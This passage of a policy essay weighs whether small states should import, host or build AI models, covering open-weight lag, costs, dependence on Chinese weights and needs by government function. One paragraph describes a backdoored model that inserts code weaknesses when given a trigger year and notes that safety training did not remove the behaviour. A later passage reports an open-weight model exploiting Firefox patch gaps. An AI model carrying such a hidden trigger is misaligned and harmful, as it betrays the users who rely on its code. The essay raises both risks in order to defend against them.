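| Main cost | Training and specialists (SEA-LION began with about $52 million) | Chips, electricity and staff | Usage fees and the supplier's conditions |
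| Who can stop it at once | The national operator | The national operator | The developer or the US government |

### How far behind open-weight models are

The scores in the table come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures the lag in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which allows comparison over time, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot, Kimi's developer, published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

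A three-month lag is short enough for much office work. A ministry that hosts Kimi in December has roughly what the best commercial customers had at the start of September, which is more than enough to shorten a briefing paper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a longer average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. It compares the gap in scores to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average at about three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing steadily.

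The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was in March or April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and governments began to worry.

Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may be longer than any published figure. This hardly matters to a ministry choosing between products, since it cannot buy a private model, but it matters to a country worried about what a hostile government or a protector can do.

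### Falling costs

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculates from five tests in mathematics, science and games that the cost of reaching a given score with AI has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the cost of a ministry's work followed the same trend, a task that costs €1 million this year would cost about €77,000 next year. Actual bills will probably fall more slowly, because officials find new and harder tasks for the models.

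Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that frontier developers, like open-weight developers, are cutting the cost of each level of performance, so the threat from open models is smaller than it appears. For example, one OpenAI model scored 75 per cent on a difficult science test at a cost of about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and another matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question in mid-2026.

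This is a good argument against hosting a model merely to save money, but a weaker one against keeping a model in reserve, because a low price doesn't help a customer whom the supplier may not serve. A reserve model only has to do a fixed list of essential jobs, so it gets cheaper every year even if the frontier moves further away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a town hall in Estonia could match last year's frontier performance with a model running on its own consumer graphics card.

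### Chinese weights on European machines

The best open-weight model is Chinese, so a small state that hosts it seems to exchange dependence on one great power for dependence on another. The degree of dependence varies with where the model runs. Moonshot also sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A ministry that uses the service sends its text to a Chinese company, which can refuse to serve it, just as an American company can.

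Running the downloaded weights in the ministry's own building removes both problems, but the model keeps whatever behavior Moonshot trained into it, such as avoiding subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Estonia's language institute could test for some of this with the methods it already uses on American models.

Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, because ordinary tests may miss it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. This does not mean that Moonshot has done anything similar, but a ministry cannot rule it out by inspecting the model's three trillion parameters. It can limit the damage by running the model without an internet connection and having another developer's model, or a person, check any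 code it writes. American models could have the same fault, and their customers are even less able to examine them.

The ministry also depends on Moonshot for the next version. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the copies already downloaded would keep working but would fall behind newer models. A government may also have to explain to Washington why it uses a Chinese model, which could matter more to Estonia than anything Moonshot might do.

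Amazon published the weights of Ergo, an American alternative to Kimi, on 1 December 2026. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs little more than a third of the memory Kimi does, or 14 H100 chips at one byte per parameter. Disks are cheap, so a cautious government could store both models and use Ergo for work on which it does not trust a Chinese model.

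### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether a country should import or build AI depends partly on its size, because many of the costs of building are the same for a small country as for a large one. A simple formula can show how the considerations fit together. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a country has N people, and an imported model brings each of them a benefit worth b a year. From this it has to subtract k, the yearly cost per person of the foreign supplier's terms, and r, the expected yearly loss per person from interruptions. Importing is then worth N(b − k − r). A domestic model provides only a share q of the benefit and has a fixed yearly cost F, so it is worth Nqb − F. Importing is better when the first amount exceeds the second:

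N[(1 − q)b − k − r] + F > 0

The expected loss from interruptions is

r = p · D · l · (1 − f)

where p is the yearly probability of an interruption, D its length in days, l the daily loss per person with no fallback, and f the share of the imported model's function that a fallback keeps going.

Let b be €500, q 0.9 and k €100. Suppose each year brings a 50 per cent chance of an 18-day interruption like the one in June 2026. Without a fallback, each day of interruption would cost €4.11 a person, three times the normal daily benefit, because work that relies on the model stops too. A fallback keeps 80 per cent of the function, so r is 0.5 × 18 × €4.11 × 0.2, or about €7.40 a person each year.

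A domestic model would save €107.40 per person by avoiding a foreign supplier's terms and interruptions, but its lower quality would lose €50, leaving a net gain of €57.40. If building the model costs €1 billion a year, the gain exceeds the cost only in a country with more than about 17 million people. If the country instead hosts an open-weight model of the same quality as the domestic one for €50 million a year, the threshold falls to about 0.9 million people.

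| Interruption | Share a fallback keeps | Expected yearly loss per person | Building pays above | Hosting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 80 per cent | €7 | 17.4 million people | 0.87 million people |
| 18 days | None | €37 | 11.5 million | 0.57 million |
| 180 days | 80 per cent | €74 | 8.1 million | 0.40 million |
| 180 days | None | €370 | 2.4 million | 0.12 million |

On the first row's numbers, Estonia and Singapore should host a model, while Iceland, Malta and Luxembourg should import one. The last three have about 1.6 million people combined, so they would pass the threshold if they shared a host. Building a model in Singapore would be justified only in the last row's situation, which a well-prepared government should avoid.

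The fallback is valuable even if the state goes on importing. With an 18-day interruption, raising f from zero to 80 per cent saves about €30 a person a year, or roughly €41 million for Estonia, so any fallback that costs less than this is worth having. The fallback also makes importing more attractive relative to building, so a domestic buffer complements foreign shelter here.

The results are very sensitive to quality. If q is 0.8 instead of 0.9, hosting is better only for countries with more than 6.8 million people, and if q is below about 0.785, importing is better for a country of any size. The cost of foreign terms matters almost as much. If it is €40 a person instead of €100, importing is always better. These two numbers are also the hardest to measure. A government can count the days of an interruption, but it can't easily put a price on the caution it shows towards its supplier's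 home country.

The formula leaves out imported chips, although a hosted model also depends on them and would fall behind without new ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of AI computing the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. The formula also treats the cost of hosting as fixed, although a larger population needs more copies of the model, and it assumes that a domestic system never breaks down.

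It also treats all days alike, although an interruption is more likely during a political crisis, when it would do the most harm. Allas points out that domestic capability can bring knowledge, skills and bargaining power even if no interruption ever happens. Perhaps most importantly, a single average hides large differences between, say, a school and an army.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The formula describes a single year, but the best choice also depends on how the technology will change. The term "frontier premium" comes from *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The article sets out four scenarios based on the size of the premium and the speed of frontier progress.

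| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Faster progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Winter-Levy and colleagues imagine a Chokepoint World in which a single company or a small group develops systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of computing produce big improvements, and developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. Allied governments may still lobby for privileged access, but the public gets much less.

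They address middle powers, so what follows for small states is an inference. When the premium is small, a hosted open-weight model does nearly everything a frontier model does, and a government should spend its money on training people to use it. If progress is also fast, the government has to replace its stored model often and reorganise its work quickly, which a small administration may find easier than a large one. When the premium is large, q falls and the formula favours importing even on bad terms. A small state then needs shelter most, and its protector can demand the most in return. Fast progress makes this worse because a buffer becomes outdated within months.

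In late 2026, different kinds of work seem to fit different scenarios. A lag of three or four months is a small disadvantage for office work, which puts most ministries near Transform or Die. Cybersecurity is closer to Chokepoint World, since the lag is about twice as long and the American government has already restricted access once. A government can therefore act without guessing which future is coming. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise countries that are unsure to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes, but warn that those that wait for certainty may act too late.

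### Leverage from a scarce input

A country could also make itself too useful to cut off by controlling a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such control valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be worse off today if it had not. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

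Neither is small by most definitions, which is unsurprising because a chokepoint usually takes decades of investment, thousands of specialists and some luck. The product must also be hard to replace, and the government must have legal authority over the company that makes it. Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips by its own count, but few of the most advanced ones, and many of its factories belong to foreign companies. Belgium comes closer with Imec, a research centre in Leuven where the leading chipmakers develop new manufacturing methods, but Imec relies on those chipmakers for money and equipment. Tanner and colleagues rank Singapore and Luxembourg among the leaders in human and institutional capacity, which is a real strength but not one that Washington depends on.

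A country must also be willing to use its leverage and able to withstand retaliation. Even the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to China under American pressure, partly because the machines contain American technology. If a smaller state threatened to withhold a component, the United States might be able to do without it for longer than that state could do without American models, cloud services and protection.

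The research organisation Forethought suggests cheaper ways to secure access. A country could host a developer's data centres in return for guaranteed access, use so much of the developer's AI that losing the country as a customer would hurt the developer, or buy shares in the company. Hosting is the most promising option for Iceland or Norway, which have plenty of renewable electricity. Heavy use gives a country the size of Malta little leverage. Norway's state fund already owns more than 1 per cent of both Microsoft and Nvidia, but shareholders have no right to a company's products.

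All three methods give the developer a reason to keep serving the country, but the developer may have no choice. Leicht thinks economic ties are enough as long as AI remains mainly a civilian technology, but not once governments treat it as a matter of security. The June 2026 order supports him, because Anthropic cut off its foreign customers despite having strong commercial reasons to keep them.

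### Public services, schools, cyber defence and armed forces

The most useful way to compare government functions is to ask whether the work gets harder when somebody else gets a better model. Tasks such as translating a letter don't, so a fixed level of ability is enough, and the advantage of frontier models shrinks as open-weight models reach that level. Defending a network does get harder, and being six months behind the frontier can be as bad next year as it is now.

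| Function | What foreign shelter can supply | What the state needs at home | Can shelter replace domestic capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Frontier models, cloud and applications | A hosted or stored model for essential work, and staff who have practised switching | For routine work; essential services need a buffer |
| Schools | Tutoring apps and teacher training | Lessons that work without AI, and text and tests in the national language | Almost entirely |
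| Cyber defence | Frontier models, warnings and repairs | Specialists on duty, quick updates and a stored model | Only in part, and the buffer cannot match the frontier |
| Armed forces | Allied models, intelligence and training | Systems that run disconnected, and practice in operating without them | Only as an addition to what the forces can do alone |

Most requests in public services are for repetitive tasks, such as summarising, translating or sorting letters by subject. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter on open models, expects open-weight models to gain ground in such tasks, while closed developers may pull ahead where they can train directly on users' feedback. A ministry can therefore buy the best foreign model for difficult work and still be fairly safe, as long as it knows which tasks must not stop, such as benefit payments and emergency calls.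 Tanner and colleagues mention power grids and emergency response as uses for which few countries would rely on an adversary's technology. A small state should be almost as careful with an ally's, since an interruption has the same effect on a hospital whoever causes it.

Schools have the weakest case for domestic capacity. Organic chemistry does not change when a developer releases a new model, and teachers taught it without AI until recently. An 18-day interruption in the summer holidays would do no harm, and in term time a class could return to its textbooks. A state does need some capacity of its own to protect its language, as the Romansh speakers' work on Apertus illustrates, but collecting text, testing models and perhaps adapting one costs far less than training a model from scratch. The longer-term danger is that teachers and pupils lose the habit of working without the app, and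 a computing reserve would not prevent that.

Cyber defence is much harder. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser publish the code that repairs a weakness before most users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can work out the weakness from the repair and exploit it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks it produced needed only one click from the victim. Anyone with enough chips can download and run that model, so no export order will take it away from criminals.

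Defenders can download open-weight models too. A stored copy may make Estonia roughly equal to an ordinary criminal gang, and against such a gang, installing updates within hours probably matters more than having the best model. A stored copy may not be enough against a hostile state with its own private model. Estonia can get help at that level only from allies or from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because no small state can afford to build a frontier model itself. Domestic spending can still make foreign help more useful, for example by paying for night staff in Tallinn who can act on a warning from Washington.

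Armed forces have long depended on foreign suppliers, and Allas gives the example of Britain's F-35 fighters. The British government says the aircraft have no off switch, but the United States could withhold software updates and spare parts, which would gradually make the fleet less capable. Depending on a model supplied through a foreign cloud is riskier because access can stop immediately. Using it may also reveal what a commander is asking about. Tanner and colleagues list leaks of intelligence and remote interference among the concerns about analysing military data on a foreign company's system.

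Chatham House argues that aligning with one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or limited technical capacity, although it leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower's priorities change. Estonia meets both conditions, so it would be foolish to refuse better American or NATO systems in order to rely on a weaker model of its own.

Estonia can require any software its soldiers need in the first days of a war to run on machines in Estonia without a connection to the supplier. It can also train soldiers to work without that software. Allas notes that navies never fully gave up navigating by the stars, although satellites are better. Similarly, an Estonian brigade that plans its fuel deliveries with an American model could plan them by hand in one exercise a year.
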